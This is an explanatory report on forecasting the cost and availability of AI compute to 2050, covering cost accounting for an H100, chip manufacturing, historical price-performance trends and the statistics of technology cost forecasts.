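# Forecasting the cost and availability of compute to 2050, and how manufacturing could lower the cost

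## What does it mean to forecast the cost of compute?

Compute is the amount of calculation that computers do or could do, and people who work on AI also use the word for the hardware that does it. A forecast of its cost is an estimate of how much calculation one dollar will buy in some later year, such as 2040 or 2050. A forecast of its availability is an estimate of how much computing hardware will exist by then, and how much of it a buyer could get. Both matter to AI developers. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that computing hardware made up 47–64% of the cost of developing four well-known models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that staff made up most of the rest.

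### Operations, speeds and dollars

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, while the total compute used in a training run (the continuous computation that produces one AI model) is measured in FLOP.

A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits that represent each number. Fewer bits allow smaller circuits and less energy per operation, so the chip can do more operations per second. Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists the peak speed of the H100, an AI processor NVIDIA released in 2022, as 67 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Part of the speedup between 32 and 16 bits comes from special circuits that only multiply grids of numbers, rather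 than from the lower precision. Comparing the speeds of two chips means little unless both are given at the same precision.

A chip's headline speed can also depend on whether it assumes sparsity, a feature that skips part of the work when enough of the numbers are zero. NVIDIA gives the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity, twice Lockwood's number. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, speeds are half as high without it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the lower figure of 989.4 trillion, and so do the calculations below.

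Real workloads fall well short of even that, because the arithmetic circuits spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. A reasonable guess for a large training run is between a third and a half.

Two measures relate compute to money. Price-performance is a chip's peak speed divided by its purchase price. An H100 at $30,000 has a price-performance of about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. FLOP per dollar is the number of operations that one dollar buys over the hardware's useful life, with all costs counted. Even specialists switch between the two. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) measures "hardware price performance" in FLOP/s per dollar in one place and in operations per dollar in another. Converting one into the other requires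 assuming a lifetime and a utilisation for the hardware.

### Making, selling, renting and using a chip

People use "the cost of a chip" for at least four different quantities.

The cost of making an H100 is the smallest of these figures. Cottier and colleagues estimated it at about $5,300, working back from analysts' figures for the chip's parts. Its successor, the B200, costs about $1,100 more to make, according to *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. The B200 estimate is the cost of producing one more module. It excludes NVIDIA's margin, and also research and software, so NVIDIA's full cost per chip is higher.

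The selling price is several times higher. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) reports that sellers were asking $25,000 to $35,000 for a single H100, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU), in July 2026. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, took this range from public listings, so firms that order tens of thousands of chips may pay a different price. The size of the markup is less in doubt. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, put NVIDIA's gross margin on the H100 above 85%. The selling price can also change a lot while the chip stays the same. NVIDIA listed its RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, at about $8,565 in March 2025 and later at $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. More expensive memory and strong demand each explain some of that rise.

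Another measure is the rent, usually in dollars per chip per hour. It is a convenient all-in measure because it covers the chip, the server, the building, the electricity and the provider's profit. But rents vary with the length of the contract, and advertised rents differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

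A forecaster of AI needs the cost of a useful operation, which can behave quite differently from the other three. Suppose a better factory process halved the cost of making an H100. NVIDIA might keep the saving, leaving buyers no better off. If it passed on the full saving, the price of a $30,000 chip would fall by about 9%.

### The formula, worked for an H100

The cost of a useful operation follows from this ratio:

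**FLOP per dollar = (peak speed × utilisation × lifetime) ÷ (chip + server and network + building + electricity)**

If a chip costs $30,000 and runs continuously for five years at 40% utilisation, it performs 989.4 trillion FLOP/s × 0.4 × 158 million seconds, or about 6.2 × 10²² FLOP. If it draws 0.7 kilowatts, it uses 30,660 kilowatt-hours over those 43,800 hours, which cost about $3,070 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip and electricity together cost roughly $33,000, so a dollar buys about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

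This overestimates FLOP per dollar, because an H100 can't work on its own. It needs a server with ordinary processors, more memory and links between chips, and a network to connect that server to thousands of others. Cottier and colleagues compared the prices of NVIDIA's complete servers with the prices of the chips inside, and found that the server multiplies the cost per chip by about 1.64. The network multiplies it again by about 1.23. With its share of the server and network included, a $30,000 chip costs about $60,500, which cuts FLOP per dollar by about half.

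Cottier and colleagues leave out the cost of the building, so the table adds $10,000 per chip for it, a round number chosen only to show the effect. The last row shows the price of the same five years at a rent of $2.35 an hour, the going rate for a one-year H100 contract in March 2026 according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

| Costs counted | Dollars per chip over 5 years | FLOP per dollar |
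|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 30,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip and electricity | 33,100 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| The same, with server and network | 63,600 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| The same, with an assumed $10,000 for the building | 73,600 | 0.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Rent at $2.35 an hour | 102,900 | 0.6 × 10¹⁸ |

So 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar is a fair round figure for an owner of H100s, who would spend about $100 million on compute for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting costs more. When Cottier and colleagues priced real training runs both ways, the estimates based on cloud rents were about twice as high on average as those based on ownership.

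All of these inputs are uncertain. The 1.64 may be too high for big clusters, because it comes from a premium line of servers that large buyers often avoid. The electricity figure excludes cooling and every part of the server except the chip, but it is also based on the chip drawing its maximum power every hour for five years. Neither simplification changes the total much, because electricity is a small share of it. Electricity matters far more in the long run, because it limits how far the total can fall once hardware is cheap.

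The assumed lifetime of the chip adds the most uncertainty. *Какая амортизация GPU?* ("What GPU depreciation?", 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that some firms have defended a useful life of about three years for an AI chip and others a longer one. SemiAnalysis recalls that financial analysts used to criticize cloud companies for assuming six. With the server and network included, the same hardware gives 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over three years and 1.2 × 10¹⁸ over six, so this accounting choice alone can change the estimate by a factor of two.

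Amortisation, which spreads a fixed cost over the units or years it serves, causes similar confusion when people quote the price of a single model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train in hardware and energy, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Both figures are correct. The smaller one includes only the part of the hardware cost that matches the value the chips lost during the training run, because they went on to do other work. Chips also lose value unevenly. Cottier and colleagues put the loss at about 28% in the first year, as newer chips overtake them, whereas spreading the cost evenly over five years would charge 20%.

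### How an AI chip is made

The chip's price is the largest item in the formula, and it results from a long production chain. The outline here follows *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

Making an AI chip starts with designing it. NVIDIA and AMD design AI chips but own no factories to make them, and Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. Engineers turn a list of requirements into a model of the circuit's logic, and software turns that model into a physical layout. The work takes firms with tens of thousands of employees a year or longer. It is worth the expense because the same AI application can cost tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips, according to an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

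The designer sends the layout to a factory, or fab. TSMC of Taiwan makes the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Each layout is designed for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as 5 nm or 2 nm. The fab starts from a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across, on which it makes many chips at once. In a process called lithography, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etches away the material that the developed coating leaves bare. It repeats this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring that connects them. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all use extreme-ultraviolet machines from the Dutch firm ASML for their most advanced chips, according to IDTechEx's *AI Chips for Data Centers and Cloud 2025-2035* (2025).

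Some of the chips on every wafer fail, and the share that work is called the yield. The fab processes the whole wafer together, so a failed chip costs as much to make as a working one. For the large pieces of silicon in the B200, Epoch AI assumes a yield between 40% and 70%. Each working piece costs 75% more at a 40% yield than at a 70% yield.

An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips in a stack beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. For the H100, TSMC does this with a technique called CoWoS, which mounts them side by side on a base that carries signals between them. A failure at this stage is expensive because nobody can recover the good silicon and memory inside a bad package. Firms such as Foxconn and Wistron then assemble the servers. *Nvidia's Christmas Present*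 (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2024) lists both firms and the three memory makers in NVIDIA's supply chain.

### Cost is one question and availability another

A price is only useful to someone who can buy at it. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 on-demand capacity was sold out for all GPU types, and customers had already booked everything due to come online until August or September. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange such rentals, so it has an interest in a tight market, but it also explains that posted prices conceal a shortage because companies that rent out GPUs on demand rarely change them. When demand rises, the machines fill up and the posted price stays the same.

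Over longer periods the limit is physical. A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would be ten thousand times larger than the $100 million run above. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar it would cost a trillion dollars, which a large government could conceivably spend. NVIDIA shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, according to the IAPS guide. At 40% utilisation, 2 million of them perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ useful FLOP a year, so the run would occupy all of them for 40 years. The formula therefore gives a price for compute that nobody could have bought, and an attempt to buy it would have raised the price of every chip on the market.

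The cost of compute matters to AI forecasters because several of their models depend on when developers can obtain some very large amount of it. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors, which predicts when transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive by estimating when enough compute to train it becomes affordable. *Transformative AI and Compute*, by Lennart Heim, breaks the model into an estimate of how much compute the training run would need and an estimate of how much a developer could use in a given year. TheUsable amount is FLOP per dollar, multiplied by the dollars someone is willing to spend and by a factor for algorithms that get more out of each operation. Cotra capped spending at about 1% of the largest economy's output. Once spending nears such a cap, any further growth has to come from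 cheaper compute or better algorithms. The calculation also assumes that enough hardware is available to buy, so a forecast of cost needs a forecast of quantity as well.

Heim also separates two ways for FLOP per dollar to rise: chips can get faster at the same price, or cheaper at the same speed. Prices could keep falling after speeds stop improving, because factories and designs would stay in use for longer and firms could spread the cost of each over more chips.

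Heim notes that Cotra thought the hardware price forecast was probably the least informed part of her model. Errors in it also compound. The halving time is the number of years it takes for the cost of a fixed amount of compute to fall by half. Between 2026 and 2050, a halving time of two years would make compute 4,096 times cheaper, and one of three years would make it 256 times cheaper. This is a sixteenfold difference, so a training run that would cost $100 million in 2050 with the shorter halving time would cost $1.6 billion with the longer one.

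## How fast has compute become cheaper so far?

Between 1940 and the 2010s, the cost of a calculation halved roughly every year and a half. Estimates of the halving time for parts of the past twenty years range from 1.7 years to almost five. They differ partly because progress has been uneven. Much of the remaining difference comes from how researchers defined a calculation and its price.

### Computers since 1940

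The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest series in 2001, estimating the cost of computing over the previous century and a half. To compare different machines, he converted their speeds into standard operations, a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives his result as an average improvement of 55% a year since 1940. At that rate, the cost halves every 1.6 years and falls by a factor of ten about every five years. The pace varied from less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s to about 80% a year after 1980.

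Nordhaus included the cost of using a machine as well as buying it. According to Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), he assumed a real interest rate of 10% a year, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. Because he held these assumptions constant, they affect the level of his series much more than its trend.

Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber found almost the same rate in 2014. In their data, the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys grew by 14.2 factors of ten in 74 years, or about tenfold every five years. Both series rely heavily on data that the roboticist Hans Moravec collected, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

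Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a different dataset in 2008 and found that the cost of an instruction fell tenfold every 5.6 years, while the cost of a floating-point operation fell tenfold every 7.7 years. AI training consists mostly of floating-point operations, so the slower rate, which halves the cost every 2.3 years, is probably the better long-run figure for AI.

### GPUs from 2006 to 2021

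Even very poor data can show the trend in a series that covers fourteen orders of magnitude. Checking whether the trend has held for the last few years takes much better data, as Katja Grace (2017) found when she and her colleagues at AI Impacts tried it. Progress over such a short period might be only half an order of magnitude, which noise in the data could hide.

AI Impacts found two usable sources of data for its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017). The first was Wikipedia's listings of peak 32-bit speeds and launch prices, mostly for GPUs. In that data, the price of the cheapest compute fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years, halving every 3 to 4.8 years. The second was an archive of scores from Passmark, which runs its own speed test on GPUs and lists their current prices. In that data, the price of compute halved every 3.7 years.

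So progress appeared to be two or three times slower than in the preceding decades. AI Impacts warned that it had found most of its mistakes by getting an unbelievable answer and then looking for the cause, so any remaining mistakes probably produced believable answers.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 GPUs on the list that researchers had used to train well-known AI models, it doubled every 2.07 years.

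The faster figure is less reliable than the slower one. Its interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that it partly reflects AI labs spending more on top GPUs over time rather than progress in hardware. They estimated about 2.5 years and judged anything below two or above three implausible.

### AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025

For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the total spent on them. This weights chips by sales, whereas lists of GPUs give a gaming card that hardly anyone bought the same weight as a chip that filled data centres. The analysis covers 24 chips, including some from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei.

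Performance here means bit-operations per second, which is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number. By this measure, doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's performance. The H100, for example, reaches about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits.

By this measure, a dollar bought 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion by the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend is an increase of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the price of compute halves every 1.7 years, with a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

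Almost all of the improvement came in the second half of the period. Until mid-2024, price-performance grew by about 6% a year because buyers mostly bought the same chip. The H100 and its close relative, the H200, made up 86% of spending in the last quarter of 2023, and their estimated price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The two main products in NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, are the GB200 and GB300, which give 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. Average price-performance then roughly doubled each year as these products grew to 79% of spending.

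Because growth was so uneven, the trend depends on the start and end dates chosen. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. In the last quarter of 2025, with the switch to Blackwell mostly complete, the average rose by only about 2%. But Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100, which NVIDIA launched in 2016. Over roughly nine years, that is also 49% a year.

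Trade policy also affects the average. The H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export rules, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about a tenth of spending in mid-2024 but had dropped out of the series by the end of 2025, which made later growth in the average look a little faster.

Google's and Amazon's chips provide much more compute per dollar than NVIDIA's in this data, mostly because Epoch AI's prices for them exclude the profit included in NVIDIA's prices. Google's TPU v6e provides 5.9 times as much compute per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and Amazon's Trainium2 provides 4.4 times as much. Neither company sold these chips during the period, so Epoch AI used what they pay their manufacturing partners. For NVIDIA's chips it used market prices, which include NVIDIA's large margin. If an H100 were priced at the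 roughly $5,300 that Cottier and colleagues estimated it costs to make, its figure would be about 4.9, between the other two. The saving is real for Google and Amazon, but an outside buyer could not have gotten it.

The series is also limited because it uses peak speeds and the price of the chip or module without the server. It stops before 2026, so it doesn't reflect that year's rise in rental prices.

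| What the researchers measured | Years | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers of all kinds, standard operations | 1940–2001 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary processors, floating-point operations | to 2008 | 2.3 |
| Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit peak speed | about 2007–2017 | 3.0–4.8 |
| 470 GPUs, 32-bit peak speed | 2006–2021 | 2.5 |
| AI chips weighted by spending, bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |

### Why the studies disagree

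The estimated rate of improvement depends on the period measured, even when the data are the same. Coyle and Hampton took the same 470 GPUs, converted the prices to 2021 dollars, and allowed the trend to change in 2015. Price-performance then doubled every 2.1 years before 2015 and every 3.7 years after, which is an improvement of about 39% and 21% a year. (They report these as logarithmic rates of 14.2 and 8.1 "per year", which are easy to misread as percentages.) The later doubling time is imprecise, with an interval of 2.7 to 6 years. Still, a forecaster in 2022 could have taken a doubling time of either 2.5 or 3.7 years from the same dataset.

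Improvement in performance per dollar slowed much more for ordinary processors. Coyle and Hampton matched processor prices to scores on standard speed tests published by SPEC. Averaged over four of these tests, performance per dollar improved by about 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% a year from 2005 to 2015, and 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. The long series from 1940 consists of machines like these, so extending it to AI chips after 2015 meant assuming that GPUs would take over from a technology that had nearly stopped getting cheaper.

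Estimates also depend on whether a study tracks the best chip or the average one. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu kept only the GPUs with the highest price-performance in each month, the doubling time rose from 2.46 to 2.95 years. AI Impacts also tracked the cheapest compute, which probably explains part of why it found slow progress. Epoch AI's spending-weighted average can grow faster than the best chip improves, because it also rises when buyers shift their spending to better chips.

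Inflation makes a smaller difference. Without adjusting for it, Epoch AI's 49% a year becomes 45%, because the dollars people spent on older chips were worth more. That gap would still compound to a factor of two over 25 years. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts with US consumer prices because there is no price index for AI goods. This compares compute with what else the money could have bought, which seems the right comparison for someone deciding how much to spend on a training run.

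### What Intel's prices show about list prices

The remaining difference is between list prices and the prices people pay. Economists have argued for years about this difference for Intel's desktop processors, and their estimates of the price decline over the same few years range from almost none to more than 40% a year.

The official US producer price index compares the price of a chip this month with the price of the same chip last month. This works as long as old chips get cheaper when better ones arrive. But suppose Intel sells a chip for $300, then launches one that is 30% faster at the same price and doesn't cut the price of the old one. The index stays flat because neither chip's price has changed, even though a buyer now gets 30% more speed for the money.

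*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of releasing it, but did so for only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. Intel had either stopped discounting most older chips or moved the discounts into private deals, and nobody outside the company knows which.

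The three economists instead used a hedonic index, which statistically compares different chip models to estimate how the price of a given level of quality changes over time. They measured quality by SPEC scores and used only prices from each chip's first year on sale. On this index, prices fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell by 6%. When they replaced the SPEC scores with technical features such as clock speed and number of cores, the decline shrank to 14% a year. They argue that clock speeds stopped rising around 2004 because of heat, so an index that relies heavily on clock speed misses other improvements in chips.

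Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Each new process node roughly halved the silicon area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of wafer rose only slowly. With a new node every three years, the cost of a transistor falls by 21% a year, and with one every two years it falls by almost 30%. If these manufacturing gains slowed, chip prices should fall more slowly too, and Flamm found that they did. His hedonic index for Intel chips, based on list prices and detailed features, fell by 73% a year around 2000 but by only 3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. Memory chip prices followed a similar path. Korean export prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose slightly over the next five years.

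Flamm also checked for hidden discounts. If Intel had begun selling older chips well below list price, shop prices should have drifted away from list prices as the chips aged. Using 1,580 monthly prices for 163 models from 2000 to 2010, he found no change in the relationship between shop and list prices after 2006. In a revised draft, Flamm (2020) attributed the finding that the rapid decline had continued unchanged to variables missing from the statistical model.

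The shop-price test is good evidence about small buyers, but it can't show what Dell or HP paid. The rapid decline in processor prices is also hard to reconcile with computer prices. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* quotes Byrne and his co-authors asking why computers hadn't become cheaper at a similar pace if their processors had.

Neither index measures quite what a forecast of compute needs. In Byrne and colleagues' regressions for the years after 2006, a chip with a 10% higher SPEC score typically cost over 20% more. Their index therefore gives gains in speed more than proportional weight, which is reasonable for measuring value to buyers but not for counting operations.

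A cruder calculation is closer to what a forecaster needs. The same paper reports that the average list price of new chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and that SPEC performance rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Together, these rates imply that the price of a unit of performance fell by about 31% a year. With Flamm's lower estimates of performance growth (17% to 25% a year from 2005 to 2016), the decline is 24% to 29%. Across all these estimates, the price halves every 1.9 to 2.5 years, which is much closer to the GPU record than the halving time implied by either the 3% or the 42%.

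Manufacturers' own cost figures are no more reliable. A chart Intel showed investors in 2012 had the cost of making a transistor falling by about 30% a year in the mid-2000s and more slowly after that. Its 2015 chart showed a mid-2000s decline of only 12% to 18% a year, and a faster decline at the newest node than at the ones before it. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from using the transistor density of actual chips to using a theoretical density.

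Epoch AI's series for AI chips shares some of these weaknesses. For every chip except the H100 and H200, it uses a single estimated price for the whole period, which leaves out later price changes.

### How much of the gain came from lower precision?

Chipmakers have repeatedly given up speed at high precision to gain speed at low precision, which can look like a slowdown in a series that tracks only one precision. In 2017, AI Impacts saw this in 64-bit performance per dollar, which over five years made no progress and then got markedly worse because GPU makers were concentrating on 32-bit speed. GPU makers have since shifted their focus to 16 bits and below. Coyle and Hampton used 32-bit speeds, so this shift may explain some of the slowdown they found in GPUs after 2015.

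A 2019 AI Impacts study, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu summarise, found that price-performance doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits, every 3 years at 16 bits, and every 1.8 years at 16 bits with circuits that multiply and add in one step. The last figure rests on only nine data points. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's own comparison, with 91 GPUs, found a doubling time of 2.3 years at 16 bits and no significant difference from 32 bits, though the interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years is wide enough that there could be one.

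According to its specifications, the H100 is about 30 times faster with 8-bit numbers than with 32-bit numbers. Shorter numbers account for a factor of four, and special circuits that multiply grids of numbers account for the remaining factor of about seven. Counting bit-operations excludes the gain from shorter numbers but still includes the gain from the circuits. So none of the 49% yearly gain from 2023 to 2025 comes from shorter numbers alone, and little of it comes from the invention of the special circuits, since NVIDIA's A100 and H100 already had them.

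The 37-fold improvement since 2016 includes the gain from those circuits, because NVIDIA introduced them a year after the P100. If they help the GB300 as much as they help the H100, everything else contributed only a factor of about five in nine years, a halving time of almost four years, which is close to Coyle and Hampton's 3.7. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that much of the recent improvement comes from redesigning chips around one kind of calculation. Chipmakers can keep refining that design, but they can't repeat the gain from switching to it.

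The gains from lower precision have a firmer limit. If halving the bits in each number doubles the speed, going from 32 bits to 4 makes computation eight times faster. A number needs at least one bit, so only two more halvings are possible, which would add at most another factor of four. Even that assumes AI models would still work with one-bit numbers.

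## How far ahead can the cost of a technology be predicted?

Past trends predict the cost of a technology fairly well a few years ahead. Over 25 years, forecasts based on them may be off by a factor of 25 or more in either direction. The four main forecasting methods are to extend the trend in cost over time, extend the trend in cost against cumulative production, forecast each component of the cost separately, or ask experts. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from chemicals and energy rather than computing.

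### Two formulas that usually agree

Gordon Moore, who ran Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a fixed percentage each year:

**cost in year t = cost today × e^(−μt)**

Here μ is the yearly rate of decline. The main alternative is the experience curve, or Wright's law, which comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs. It relates cost to cumulative production, the number of units ever made, instead of to the date:

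**cost = cost today × (cumulative production ÷ cumulative production today)^(−ω)**

The exponent ω determines how much the cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates ω at 0.849 for transistors, so each doubling cut their cost by about 44%. The paper's other estimates imply cuts of 38% for DRAM and 23% for solar panels.

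Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. If it grows at a steady rate r, then after t years it is e^(rt) times today's level. Wright's law raises that to the power −ω to get the cost relative to today's, which is e^(−ωrt). This is Moore's law with μ = ωr. For transistors, ω was 0.849 and r was 0.582, so the predicted μ is 0.494. The measured μ was 0.498, which means the cost fell by about 39% a year.

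*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies it studied. Cumulative production also grows more smoothly than yearly production, because one bad year barely changes the total. So past data seldom show which formula is right.

A large buyer can make a technology cheaper by ordering more of it if making more units lowers the cost, but not if costs just fall with time. A correlation between cost and production can't show which is happening, because people also buy more of something when it gets cheaper. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) cites a study of production in the Second World War which indicates that extra demand did lower prices. But even there, a simple time trend predicted costs about as well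 as Wright's law did.

### When production growth slows or surges

In Lafond and colleagues' data, the cumulative production of transistors grew by about 79% a year. If that growth fell to 20% a year for a decade, transistors would still become about 145 times cheaper under Moore's law, but only about 4.7 times cheaper (1.2^(10 × 0.849)) under Wright's law.

The gap is smaller for technologies with a lower ω. If solar and wind power kept growing at their recent rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 using Moore's law, and $12 to $15 using Wright's law with plausible rates of deployment. They consider this difference small compared with the other uncertainty in the forecast.

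A surge in production has the opposite effect. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues estimated that solar production doubled roughly every three years. At that pace, if each doubling cuts the cost by 23%, the cost of panels falls by a factor of 2.4 in ten years. If production doubled every 18 months, the cost would fall by a factor of 5.8 under Wright's law, but still only 2.4 under Moore's law.

Anyone using Wright's law must also decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the electrolysers that make hydrogen from water, finds that forecasts differ substantially depending on whether experience in one region, or with one variant of the technology, is assumed to lower costs in others, even when the saving per doubling is the same. The choice matters for compute too, because the cumulative production of AI chips, a new category, can double very quickly, while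 the total for all advanced chips grows much more slowly. A forecaster who takes the saving per doubling from one category and the growth rate from the other will get a meaningless answer.

### Tests on past data

To test a formula, researchers fit it to the data up to some past year and compare its forecasts with what happened next. Nagy and colleagues did this with six formulas, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of their 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. A formula based only on yearly production, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. Another formula, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

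Forecasting errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on 51 technologies and found that Wright's law was only slightly better than Moore's. When one formula predicted too low a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. The test applied Wright's law using the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. For a forecast to a fixed date such as 2050, having to guess probably cancels the law's small advantage, unless there is good reason to expect production growth to change.

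*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes a test that fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014. The actual counts from 2014 to 2018 all fell within the predicted range. The forecast covered only four years, and it was for the number of transistors on a chip, not their cost.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

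**log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock**

In this model, shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the cost by 20% this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. In a forecast from a trend line fitted to the same data, the increase would be temporary and the cost would return to the line.

The shocks accumulate, so forecasts get worse the further ahead they look:

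**variance of the forecast ≈ s² × (t + t²/m)**

Here s is the typical size of the yearly shocks in logarithms, t is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, s²t, comes from future shocks. The second, s²t²/m, comes from estimating the trend with limited data. The average of m yearly changes has a variance of s²/m, and the forecast repeats the error in that average every year for t years, which multiplies the variance by t².

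Suppose s is 0.2, which means that yearly changes typically differ from the trend by about 20%, and there are 15 years of data. For a forecast 25 years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (25 + 625/15), or 2.67, and its square root is 1.63. A 95% range extends 1.96 times that amount on each side of the central forecast, which is 3.2 in logarithms, or a factor of about 25. So if the central forecast is that compute will become 1,000 times cheaper, the range is from 40 to 25,000 times cheaper.

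| Years ahead | 95% range, as a factor either way (s = 0.2, m = 15) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 15 | 9 |
| 25 | 25 |

More than 60% of the variance at 25 years comes from uncertainty about the trend, so more data would help: 40 years of data would reduce the factor from 25 to 12. But some technologies are noisier than the example. Farmer and Lafond estimated s at 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, and found that technologies that improve faster generally have larger shocks. They had nearly four decades of data for each, which gives a factor at 25 years of about 21 for transistors and 130 for DRAM.

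Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks tend to resemble those of the year before, so they cancel out less than independent shocks would. With their correction for this, the factor of 25 in the example becomes about 75.

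These ranges are much wider than the ones people usually attach to trends in compute. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 95% interval for the doubling time of GPU price-performance was 2.24 to 2.72 years. Over 24 years, those doubling times give improvements of about 1,700 and 450 times, which differ by less than a factor of four. The interval shows only how precisely they measured the average trend from 2006 to 2021, so it isn't a forecast range.

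### Forecasting the components separately

A technology's total cost can fall quickly for decades and then more slowly because one component never got cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer found this in wind power. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the cost of installing them and of everything else a wind farm needs hasn't fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. They therefore expect wind electricity to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35. Panel costs and the other costs of solar power have each fallen by about 12% a year, so they see no such floor for solar.

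The same reasoning applies to compute. In the H100 example above, the chip accounted for $30,000 of the $63,600 spent on the chip, server, network and electricity. If the chip became free and the other costs stayed the same, the total would fall by slightly less than half.

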